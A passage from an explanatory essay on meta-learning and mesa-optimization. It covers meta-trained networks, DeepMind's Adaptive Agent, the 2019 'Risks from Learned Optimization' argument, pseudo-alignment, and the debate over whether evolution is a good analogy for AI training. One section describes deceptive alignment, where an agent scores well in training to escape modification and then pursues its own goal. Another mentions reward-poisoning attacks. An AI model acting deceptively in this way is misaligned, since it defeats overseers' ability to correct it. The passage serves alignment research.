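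### Comparing networks with an ideal player

A player who keeps these counts and always makes the choice with the highest expected total is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it starts with the true odds of meeting each task, updates them correctly after each observation, and acts on the result as well as possible. In theory, a network that fully optimizes the outer objective should also be Bayes-optimal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether this happens in practice and whether trained networks also resemble the ideal player internally.

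The researchers chose 14 small tasks with a known best solution. Ten involved predicting the next item in a random sequence, such as coin tosses, and four were two-armed bandits. Each lasted 20 steps. For the prediction tasks, they fed the same sequence to a network and to the ideal predictor and measured how far their predicted probabilities differed. For the bandits, they compared only the rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. By the end of training, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the best solutions, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

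Comparing the internal states took more work because the ideal player's state is a short list of numbers, such as the counts above, while the network's state is the activity of many units. Mikulik and colleagues first reduced the network's activity to as many dimensions as the ideal state had, keeping the directions in which it varied most. They then trained a small separate network to translate the states of one player into states of the other. In a good translation, the translated state is close to the state the other player reached after the same history, and the other player produces the right output from the translated state.

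Translation from the network to the ideal player passed both tests, matching its states and its outputs. In the opposite direction, the states matched fairly well but the outputs were often wrong. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they lead to the same ideal state, but they may lead to two different states in the network. A translation gives only one network state for each ideal state, so it can't reproduce both.

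The output test is important because the state test alone is easy to pass. Untrained networks often did about as well on it as trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after each history, so a translator can recover the counts even though the network doesn't use them.

The tasks were tiny, and Mikulik and colleagues caution that their conclusion depends on the network being able to represent the best strategy and on training finding it. The imitation test suggests that the network could represent the best strategy for the largest bandit in Duan and colleagues' experiments, but training apparently did not find it. In harder tasks, training will usually stop short of the best strategy, and little is known about what networks do instead.

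Bayes-optimality also depends on what the outer loop scores. An outer loop that rewards the average return produces agents that are indifferent to risk, valuing a guaranteed payment of 1 the same as an even chance of 2 or nothing. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to risk and to whether they know little about their situation.

### What such a network pursues

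A Bayes-optimal network collects as much reward as possible, on average, on its training tasks, so its behaviour on them fully meets the outer criterion. We can't infer from this what it would pursue on other tasks, or whether it pursues anything. The states that Mikulik and colleagues matched are records of past observations. A fixed rule can turn such records into actions without containing a goal, and such a rule may be all that a network uses on a 20-step bandit. Whether networks like this count as mesa-optimizers depends partly on whether they search.

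If a trained network has an objective, an obvious candidate is the reward number it receives as an input. Another is something that usually accompanied reward in training, such as the red target in the maze. The network could also use the number only as evidence about which actions work. In the eleven-armed bandit, the network used the size of the last arm's reward to identify the good arm to pull next, so a reward of 0.2 was as useful as one of 0.9.

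A network may also learn to ignore its reward input. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of two-armed bandits in which the first arm always gives a much higher reward. An RL²-type network trained on this family will pull the first arm immediately, whatever rewards it receives. That is the best strategy in training, but it fails completely if the second arm becomes the better one. This example is an illustration rather than a measured result, but it follows from how the outer loop works, because training doesn't push the network to depend on the reward input if the arm's position already predicts the reward. Kirsch and colleagues expect networks to absorb many such biases from realistic sets of tasks.

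One way to investigate is to remove or change the reward input. Wang and colleagues removed it, and performance dropped to chance on all their bandits and on the two-step task. They don't make clear when they removed it. If they removed it throughout training, the result shows only that no player can find the better arm without feedback. If they removed it only at test, the result shows that the trained network relied on it, but a network that used it purely as evidence would have done so too.

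A later experiment changed the reward number instead. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes how an adversary can influence a trained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, by corrupting the rewards it receives as it learns new tasks through its activity. According to the paper, this was the first study of such attacks in meta-reinforcement learning. The network's behaviour does depend on the number, but this again fits both explanations, because a network would follow a false number whether it pursued the number for its own sake or treated it as reliable evidence of which actions succeed. The paper aims to train networks to withstand the corruption, and a network that learned to discount suspicious rewards would be hard to describe as pursuing the number for its own sake.

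No published experiment seems to have settled whether networks of the RL² type pursue the reward signal or the target it was paired with in training. A plain bandit can't separate the two, because the reward signal is the only sign of success. The maze task could be used to test this, since its target is visible. After training, one could reward the network for reaching some other spot in the first episode and see whether, in the second, it returned to that spot or looked for the red target. Duan and colleagues report no such test.

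*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) uses a simpler problem to show that observing ordinary runs cannot replace this kind of intervention. The type of floor at the start, grass or sand, indicates where an agent will find a reward later. One agent remembers the floor internally, while another relies on something in its surroundings, such as where it is standing. Both reach the reward, so no number of ordinary runs would reveal the difference. Changing the surroundings halfway through a run reveals it, because only the second agent then goes wrong.

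### The Adaptive Agent

The early experiments used a few narrow families of tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) applied the same method to a huge supply of generated tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes this as combining two of Clune's three pillars.

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close together. The program can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. During training, the agent got up to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts, as in RL².

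Most random tasks are far too hard or too easy to learn from, so the training program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. The agent trained on tasks from this archive, and the program occasionally tested a new random task and added it if its estimated regret was high enough. Tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although the program didn't select for complexity. Agents trained with this curriculum did much better than agents trained on randomly chosen tasks.

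The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, with a pool of 25 billion tasks to draw on. A version that could also cooperate with another player had 533 million parameters, which Bauer and colleagues believed made it the largest model anyone had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning at the time. Two design choices proved essential:

- **Memory:** a plain recurrent network could not adapt in this world, so AdA used a transformer, which can look back directly at its record of earlier moments.
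- **A teacher:** large networks trained from scratch did badly. They did much better if they spent the first four billion steps partly imitating a smaller network that had already been trained.

Bauer and colleagues tested the single-player agent on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, and it improved with further attempts on more than 80% of them. They also gave 30 handwritten tasks to both the agent and human players. On most of these, AdA improved at least as steeply as the humans, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The agent failed at some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand. Training also limited how long the agent could keep learning. An agent trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13, while one trained with up to 24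 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for over half an hour.

AdA receives both its previous reward and a coded description of its goal, and could follow either. XLand gives a reward exactly when the goal is satisfied, so the two always agree, and success on a new task can't show which one guides the agent. The outer loop produced the agent and chose its training tasks, but it did not create new kinds of goal, because people designed the language in which the generator writes goals.

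AdA learned from its own trial and error, but a transformer can also acquire a learning procedure from existing data. Algorithm Distillation, introduced in 2022, uses such data to train a network to carry out a reinforcement-learning algorithm in its activity. In their 2026 survey, Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that once needed a purpose-built training scheme like AdA's. They add that it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning without precise definitions and measures.

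## The 2019 argument that search can produce mesa-optimizers

The experiments with recurrent networks left open whether a trained network pursues a goal. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a definition that would let researchers answer this for any network whose inner workings they could read. They also argued, on theoretical grounds, that training may produce networks that fit the definition, and that the objectives of these networks may well differ from the one used to train them. They expected such networks mainly among systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing one at the time would require an artificial setup.

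### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, the job a designer or training process shaped it to do, from its goal, which it has only if it optimizes for something itself. A bottle cap has a purpose because someone chose its design to keep water in, but it has no goal because it doesn't search through options itself. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A planning program fits this definition, as does gradient descent, which searches through possible weights for a network.

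"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the outer loop the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the base optimizer finds a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it searches with is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and doesn't imply a second agent hidden inside it. The paper also defines a behavioural objective, which is the objective a perfect observer would infer from a system's actions. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, but a brick's only restates how it behaves and predicts nothing interesting.

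The system can then fail to do what people want in two ways. An outer alignment problem occurs when the base objective fails to capture the programmers' intention. Even a perfect reward function would not solve an inner alignment problem, in which the mesa-objective fails to match the base objective.

The idea is older than these names. In *Mesa-Optimization*, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom trace a similar suggestion to a message Wei Dai posted in 2003, and note that people later wrote of "inner optimizers" and "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace "daemon" because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the optimizer sound too much like a person.

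### Asking for an optimizer, and getting one unasked

Hubinger and colleagues chose the prefix "mesa" as the Greek for "below", to contrast with "meta", above. A meta-optimizer, such as a system that tunes the settings of gradient descent, has the task of producing a good optimizer. In mesa-optimization, nobody sets that task. The base optimizer looks for a network that can play chess or get through mazes, and the network it finds performs a search because searching helps with those tasks. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that they are not concerned with the product of meta-optimization, although one could call it a learned optimizer.

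This makes it unclear whether the argument applies to an AI-GA. Clune wants the outer loop to produce learners, and one of his three pillars is a search for learning algorithms, so on a strict reading the whole scheme would count as meta-optimization and be exempt. But Hubinger and colleagues named RL² and its DeepMind counterpart as the existing work that came closest to producing mesa-optimizers, and the designers of those systems also set out to produce learners. They explain that in meta-learning a designer can either make optimization the explicit task or set a varied range of ordinary tasks and rely on training to produce a network that learns, because no other network would do well.

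The designer's intentions therefore can't mark the boundary. For the question of goals, it matters more whether a person specified the learner's objective. In MAML a person did, but in RL² training alone determines the objective, if there is one. The argument about mesa-objectives therefore applies fully to RL², even though it was designed to produce a learner.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a chain of AI services in which each service develops the next. They observe that a service in the middle could be a meta-optimizer of the one below it and a mesa-optimizer relative to the one above. A learning rule that a complete AI-GA discovers would be in the same position. It might train agents towards an objective other than the one the outer loop scores, and the agents might then search for something different from both.

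RL² could be the closest example even if its networks are not mesa-optimizers. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said he didn't know whether they search, because researchers could not look inside them well enough to tell. He guessed that most networks of the time did not search. He thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was probably a collection of heuristics that training had selected because they win games, with no coherent objective of its own.

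### A toy model of when search pays

A network can play perfect tic-tac-toe by following a few simple rules, so learning to search would not improve its play. Chess has too many positions for a few simple rules to be enough. The best chess programs of 2019 combined learned judgement with hand-coded look-ahead search, and Hubinger and colleagues think an ordinary reinforcement learner would plausibly have to learn something similar to play well.

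Their toy model describes this choice as a division of effort. They measure effort in bits of optimization power, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half, so that choosing one option out of eight takes three bits. The base optimizer can use its bits to tune the network's responses to particular situations, or it can use them to build a capacity for search, which the network then applies to whatever situation it meets. The best amount of search is

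x* = arg max over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x]

where f(x) can't exceed P. The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the optimization power, in bits, that the network applies by itself in each situation.
- P is the total power that the base optimizer has to spend, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- f(x) is the part of P that it must spend to obtain a network capable of x bits.
- N is the number of different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy.

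The base optimizer uses the remainder, P − f(x), for direct tuning, and must divide it among all N situations. The network's own x bits are not divided, because the network can apply all of them to each situation it faces.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. Suppose, for illustration, that P = 100 and f(x) = x². The total then grows with x until x reaches N/2 or 10, whichever is smaller. At x = 10, the capacity for search uses up the whole budget.

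| Situations N | Best x | Total bits per situation | Total with no search (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With two situations, search improves the total by only 1%. With 20, it doubles the total and leaves no training bits for tuning. With 100, the network that searches still gets 10 bits in each situation, while a network that relies on tuning gets one. In general, with N situations, adding search is worthwhile until the next bit would take N bits of training, because a bit of search helps in every situation, whereas a bit of tuning helps in only one.

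### Where the toy model could fail

Real situations overlap, and a habit that helps in one maze usually helps in others, so the effective N can be much smaller than the number of mazes. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, because an environment's large-scale features can stay the same while its details vary randomly. They also assume that f does not depend on N, since a general search procedure looks much the same wherever one uses it, but they concede that this is only approximately true. A network also has limited computation for each decision, which limits x however large N becomes.

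Another difficulty, which the smooth curve x² leaves out, is that a search procedure has several parts and may do nothing useful until most of them are in place. Suppose that any search requires an initial 60 bits, so f(x) = 60 + x². Search then does worse than plain tuning for every N up to 15 and better, narrowly at first, from 16. Even where search does better, training may not produce it. With 20 situations, a network that had used the 60 bits but could not yet search would get 2 bits per situation, compared with 5 for a network that never started. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements and could easily stall before crossing such a drop in performance. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. In the largest slot-machine game, reinforcement learning failed to find a strategy that the same kind of network could learn by imitation, which hints at this problem.

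The model also adds the two kinds of effort together, which assumes that the network's own search always serves the base objective, at least in training. The formula doesn't require the x bits to come from search, either. They could come from a network that adapts as it runs by counting wins and losses and following a fixed rule. The model therefore gives stronger support to the claim that varied environments favour adaptation at run time than to the claim that they favour mesa-optimizers.

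Hubinger and colleagues give a separate argument, based on compression, that training can produce search. Describing the route through one long maze means listing every turn, while a procedure that solves any maze can be short. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze. A penalty on computing time instead favours storing the route, since looking up an answer is faster than searching for one.

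### Selection by behaviour alone

If training does produce a mesa-optimizer, two lines summarize how its objective relates to the base objective:

θ* = arg max over θ of 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy. In the second line, the network with weights θ finds the policy π_θ that is best by its own objective, O_mesa. In the first line, the base optimizer scores that policy by O_base and picks the weights whose policy scores highest. O_mesa influences selection only through the behaviour it causes, since it doesn't appear in the first line. The formula assumes that the network finds the best policy for its objective, which real networks will do only approximately.

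Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent whose objective was to reach something red would earn the same score in training. Suppose the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. If it still goes to the door, it is robustly aligned in this respect. If it navigates just as skilfully to a red object, it is pseudo-aligned. It might also get lost, which would be an ordinary failure of competence and much less worrying than a capable agent heading for the wrong place.

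*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes several ways pseudo-alignment can arise. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective correlates with the base objective during training. For example, a robot scored on clean floors in training might have the mesa-objective of maximizing the dust in its vacuum cleaner. As long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, the robot cleans well. In a room with a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

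In approximate alignment, the network has roughly the right objective but cannot represent it exactly. For example, if the score depends on a precise chemical measure of cleanliness and a small network can only represent "no visible dirt", the network will go wrong wherever the two differ. A larger network would reduce this error, but by the 2019 argument it would also be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer.

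In suboptimality alignment, a learner's good behaviour depends on a mistake. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence might clean because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and so do well in training. If it later learns that the dirt still exists somewhere else, it stops cleaning, so a better understanding makes its behaviour worse. Sorg's bird, whose reward for novelty compensated for its poor eyesight, had a similar weakness, although the researchers had chosen that reward knowingly.

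### Why the objective may well be a proxy

In the red-door mazes, both objectives fit the training data equally well. Machine-learning researchers call this unidentifiability. Hubinger and colleagues think it makes every other source of pseudo-alignment worse, because usually many wrong objectives will fit the data but only a few right ones will.

Collecting more informative data doesn't always help. In another of the paper's examples, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. The base objective rewards light, which can be worked out from the delay between press and reward. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light both press it as often as they can. The base optimizer selects agents only by their behavior, so it can't use that information.

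The likelihood of a wrong objective depends on more than how many wrong objectives there are. Among networks that score equally, a training process favours some kinds over others, and Hubinger argued in the AXRP interview that these inductive biases determine which objective emerges. His paper gives reasons to expect them to favour proxies. There are more pseudo-aligned objectives than objectives that match the base objective exactly, so some of them will probably be simpler than any exact match. Proxies may also emerge first, because an agent can benefit from pursuing a proxy as soon as it can predict how its actions affect that proxy, whereas pursuing the base objective may also require it to understand how the proxy affects that objective.

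A proxy also saves the learner computation. Without one, the agent has to work out during each episode how food, tools or open doors contribute to its final score, and it can make mistakes. If the base optimizer has already built the useful connections into the mesa-objective, the agent can use its computation for planning. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation. The connection between proxy and score must be fairly stable but need not be perfect.

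Of the reasons they give, this one has the best experimental support, which predates their paper. The thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found was such a shortcut, although it was a reward the researchers could read directly rather than an objective hidden in a network's weights. Penalizing computing time as a safeguard should make mesa-optimizers rarer, but by the same reasoning it makes any that do arise more likely to pursue proxies.

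An outer loop that specifies its learners indirectly adds another pressure, toward short descriptions. Ordinary deep learning sets each weight of the network directly, whereas evolution has to build brains through DNA, which holds a limited amount of information. An architecture search may face a similar limit if it must learn one way of building networks that works for many different problems. The need for a short description favours search, which replaces a long list of responses with a compact procedure. It also favours objectives that are easy to state in terms of what the learner can sense. An outer criterion such as "descendants" or "average performance over all problems" would need a long description if nothing in the learner's surroundings reveals it.

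The comparison with DNA fits some searches better than others. In Real's architecture search, the bottleneck restricted only the wiring, because gradient descent set each child network's weights directly. The comparison fits better when the learners also develop their own objectives.

### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues expect that a capable mesa-optimizer, given enough varied training, will have to represent the base objective somewhere, but it might do so in its model of the world while keeping a different objective. If it understands that training will modify it when it scores badly, it has a reason to score well until the threat of modification has passed. They call this deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat will eventually end. In their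 example, an agent crosses a small grid five times, and training can modify it only after the first two crossings. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes straight to B, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice first, it can then reach B three times. During the deception, the agent's own objective has almost no effect on its behaviour, so selection barely acts on that objective, much as in the shielding that Ackley and Littman described. The example assumes that the agent knows all the rules, and the 2019 paper calls its analysis of whether training would produce such an agent speculative.

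### Is search too narrow a test?

Soon after the argument appeared, Abram Demski responded in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. In what he calls selection, a system generates candidates, gets feedback on each and tries again, and only the final choice counts. In control, the system has only one attempt, so every action matters. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to correct its course in flight because it can't try many paths and keep the best. The 2019 definition of an optimizer covers only selection.

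The 2019 definition leaves out some powerful systems. Demski compares a plant to a very complex thermostat, which achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings although no part of it seems to represent a target. A guided missile may even have a simple model of where its target is, but if it steers by formula, it has no goal in the 2019 sense. A chess program is a controller because each move affects the rest of the game, and it uses selection internally to choose each move. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a powerful one, but he suspects that systems become agent-like before they reach that point.

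Demski classes the slot-machine problem used in RL² as control, because every pull counts toward the player's winnings as well as providing information. If RL² networks only apply a fixed rule to their record of wins and losses, they are not mesa-optimizers by the 2019 definition, even though RL² is the work closest to producing them.

*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans, the usual prototype of a mesa-optimizer, clearly don't meet the definition because most human optimization is implicit. But Hubinger said in an interview that a person who mostly acts on habit and instinct still counts, because people search and plan some of the time, including when they decide which habits to adopt. He called humans a non-central example and warned against relying too much on the comparison with evolution.

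His main reason for keeping the narrow definition is that it lets one ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. The answer depends on which internal structures training favours, for instance because they are simple. If "optimizer" means anything that seems from outside to pursue a goal, it covers all sorts of structures, and one can't say how simple they are. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* adds a practical reason. If the models that worry people most do search internally, researchers might be able to separate them into parts, which could help with alignment, though the commenter is unsure whether those models do search internally. Another commenter thinks that talk of mesa-optimization is too specific, because the practical worry is about harmful generalization more broadly.

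The requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is also hard to apply. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, imagined a maze program with a variable named "utility" that stands for the longest path and a function named "maximizer" that minimizes because of a programmer's mistake, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger said that the program's objective is therefore the shortest path, despite the names, and that a tool able to read the names but not the function would mislead its user. Someone who finds what looks like an objective in a network therefore also has to know what the rest of the network does with it.

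The definition matters more for some parts of the argument than for others. An agent that does no search could learn to move towards anything red and would still go wrong in the blue-door maze, so unidentifiability and proxies can cause trouble in controllers too. Deception of the kind in the grid example, however, requires a system that works out the consequences of its actions in advance. Demski similarly thinks that a system without internal selection might still be severely misaligned, but would not turn on its makers according to an explicit plan. Hubinger accepts that mesa-optimizers may not include every model that people should worry about, and his paper leaves open whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

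There is now some evidence that training can produce internal search that nobody designed. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* examines an agent trained with a model-free method, which includes no planning procedure. The paper identifies concepts in the network that are useful for planning, traces how the agent forms plans from them, and shows by intervening on those plans that they affect its behaviour. The agent also performed better when it had more time to compute, and its method closely resembled a search that proceeds from both ends at once. Internal evidence of this kind was missing for RL² in 2021. The evidence concerns how the agent reaches its choices and does not establish whether its objective differs from the reward.

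### The conditions applied to the three pillars

Clune's environments pillar affects the toy model most directly, because a generator that keeps producing new worlds keeps increasing N. The increase is smaller than the number of worlds suggests, because XLand's tasks share the same physics and draw on the same kinds of rule, so much of what an agent learns in one carries over to the next. Even so, DeepMind's agent had to adapt within each task to do well, as the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues also expect more mesa-optimizers in environments that contain people, because predicting someone who plans requires machinery that an agent could reuse for its own planning. The same is presumably true of worlds full of competing artificial agents, which Clune feared for other reasons.

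Varied environments could also bring the inner objective closer to the outer criterion. If the generator produces doors of every colour, chasing red no longer works in training. But the generator has to vary the feature that matters, and an open-ended generator doesn't select environments for that purpose. POET altered the terrain in thousands of ways but never separated forward movement from reward. More complex environments also contain more proxies, and using one saves the learner more work.

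The search for learning algorithms mainly involves memory and reachability. A network that carries information from one step to the next can spread a long search over many steps, so Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour mesa-optimization. RL² and its successors depend on this kind of memory. Learning algorithms may be hard to reach, however, because a half-formed learning rule produces no learning. Houthooft and colleagues had to start with a hand-written loss before evolution could improve on it. Short lifetimes should favour proxies, for the same reason that the thirst penalty helped.

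Architecture search determines what kinds of computation are possible. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call the set of procedures that a design allows its algorithmic range in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of their paper. A plain lookup table will never search, however it is trained, while a large network with memory might. An outer loop that selects for performance on varied tasks would tend to add memory and depth if they help, which would widen this range without anyone intending it. If the loop also selects for speed, it discourages search and encourages proxies. The architecture limits which objectives a network can represent and how accurately, but it does not fix the objective, because the weights are set later.

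A complete AI-GA also fits poorly with Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that the base objective stays the same during training. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can control the creativity of an open-ended search productively and predictably. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) goes further and argues that such systems have no fixed, explicit objective, so their values can change over time and emerge from the interaction of many parts. This claim is too strong for POET, where every walker trained on the same written reward throughout the run. If the search also generated the rewards, as Clune proposes, one could still compare an agent's objective with the reward of the world that trained it. But agents would move between worlds that reward different things, and an agent's objective could match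 its latest reward perfectly even though no person had written or approved that objective.

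## The dispute over evolution and humans, 2019 to 2026

Natural evolution is the only search known to have produced generally intelligent learners, so it is the only real case where people can compare what an outer loop selected for with what such learners pursue. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether anything about AI can be learned from this comparison. They have argued mostly in forum posts and comments, relying more on reasoning about biology and machine learning than on experiments.

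### The argument and its caveat

Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate how a mesa-objective can differ from a base objective. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection works like an outer loop. Its criterion is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them.
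2. This selection produced human brains, which search and plan for themselves.
3. Human brains pursue food, sex, friendship, knowledge and much else, but hardly anyone aims to spread their genes, and some people decide not to have children.
4. A strong outer search over artificial learners may therefore also produce learners that pursue something other than its criterion.

Hubinger and colleagues contrast humans with plants, which only follow heuristics that selection has already tested. Humans also do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, and in new situations their own objectives determine what they do. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. That fits the word "may" in the conclusion, because a single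 case can show that a search sometimes has this result, but not how often.

Others have drawn stronger conclusions. The dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) starts from a passage by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they invented condoms instead of starting to eat and mate for the sake of fitness. Soares expects AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. The human case must be much more than an existence proof to support this prediction. Humans must have departed a long way from what evolution selected for, and the cause must also be present in AI training.

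### Whether fitness was ever a target

Kaj Sotala rejects the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines a breeder selecting moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of the light form of a gene, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third, which raises the light form's share of the gene pool from 60% to 67.5%. Counting the copies that each form passes on gives the light form a fitness of 45 and the dark form 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths, and it would be odd to say that he was optimizing for fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper on evolutionary theory, similarly argues that each of four definitions of fitness measures the intensity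 of selection, and concludes that one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common until the air cleared. Some bacteria evolve a toxin and an antidote to it. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes the toxin and then the antidote, and toxin producers regain the advantage. Sotala concludes that no single target shaped human minds, so there is no reason to expect them to pursue one. He thinks an AI trained on a fixed criterion, such as labelling pictures correctly, should be much more likely to do what engineers selected it for.

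A commenter on Sotala's post replied that both descriptions fit the same process. Animals that grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat have undergone constant selection for that conditional rule. Extending the rule to every possible environment would give fitness again, but no animal carries the whole rule because it would be far too complex. The commenter expects the same of AI, since training on human values will produce the simplest way to match those values on the training data. Sotala is right that evolution did not aim at fitness and miss, but a constant criterion doesn't solve the problem of the red doors.

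### How far humans have departed

Sotala also disputes the third premise. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, who wrote that the link between human behaviour and reproductive fitness survived the introduction of farming but broke when people developed technology such as contraception. Sotala replies that people have always limited the size of their families, if necessary by neglect or infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom they are an asset. In his view, selection gave humans several desires, including to have sex, have children and look after them, and people still weigh these against other things much as they always did.

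Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He scores species by their number of gene copies, which he says puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. He also argues that if intelligence often led a species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations, built by dinosaurs or elephants, for example. He grants that this evidence is biased, because we would not be here to look for ruins if our own ancestors had stopped reproducing.

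A commenter on Cannell's post objected to the score because selection within a species favours genes that become more frequent relative to other genes, whatever happens to the total. Suppose that carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene A will spread to every member, even if the species then dies out. By relative frequency, people who choose to have fewer children than they could raise are failing, and many of them know it. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans do well by any reasonable measure. The commenter thought selection at those levels was far too weak to matter much.

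Cannell and Soares disagree partly because Cannell asks whether humans score well on fitness, while Soares asks whether people aim for that score. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares makes the modest claim that people regularly trade fitness off against other values. People can do this and still have a large population, just as the agents with a built-in dislike of thirst ate more than those rewarded only for eating. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue similarly points out that human genes have been copied very successfully even though people don't have copying them as a goal.

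But a high score in the past doesn't guarantee one in the future. In many developed countries, women now have fewer children on average than it takes to keep the population stable. Some commenters on Cannell's post expect selection to correct this, as groups with larger families replace the others. Another doubts it, because culture changes much faster than gene frequencies. The corresponding question for a designer is whether the outer loop keeps running after the learner is released, and whether it is fast enough to matter.

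Sotala's view that people still have their old desires also allows for large changes in behaviour. One of his critics distinguishes drives that more or less fix the action, such as blinking, from abstract ones such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people learned how diseases work, set up international organizations and wiped out smallpox, all without acquiring a new desire. An AI with constant but abstract goals could also start behaving very differently when its knowledge or options change. Sotala agreed that behaviour can shift, though he thought people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease and might have cheered. He accepts that an AI's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount, but rejects the claim that human history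 shows it will change catastrophically by default. This seems about right as a reading of the human evidence, and it does not refute the original existence proof.

### What a genome can specify

Alex Turner offers an explanation of why human goals have so little to do with fitness. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but the engineer can't write code in advance to find it, because nobody knows where in the network the concept will form or how the network will encode it. The genome has the same problem with a concept such as death. It can wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina, whose position is predictable, and have that detector trigger a reward, but according to Turner it can't wire a fear response to the thought of dying.

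This problem could be avoided if concepts formed in roughly the same place in every brain. Turner answers that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit tied to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was meant to produce. He considers it possible that the genome overcame the problem in a way that engineers could copy, that it did so in a way they can't, or that it never reaches most human concepts. He favours the last possibility, and in successive revisions put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought at between 3% and 8%.

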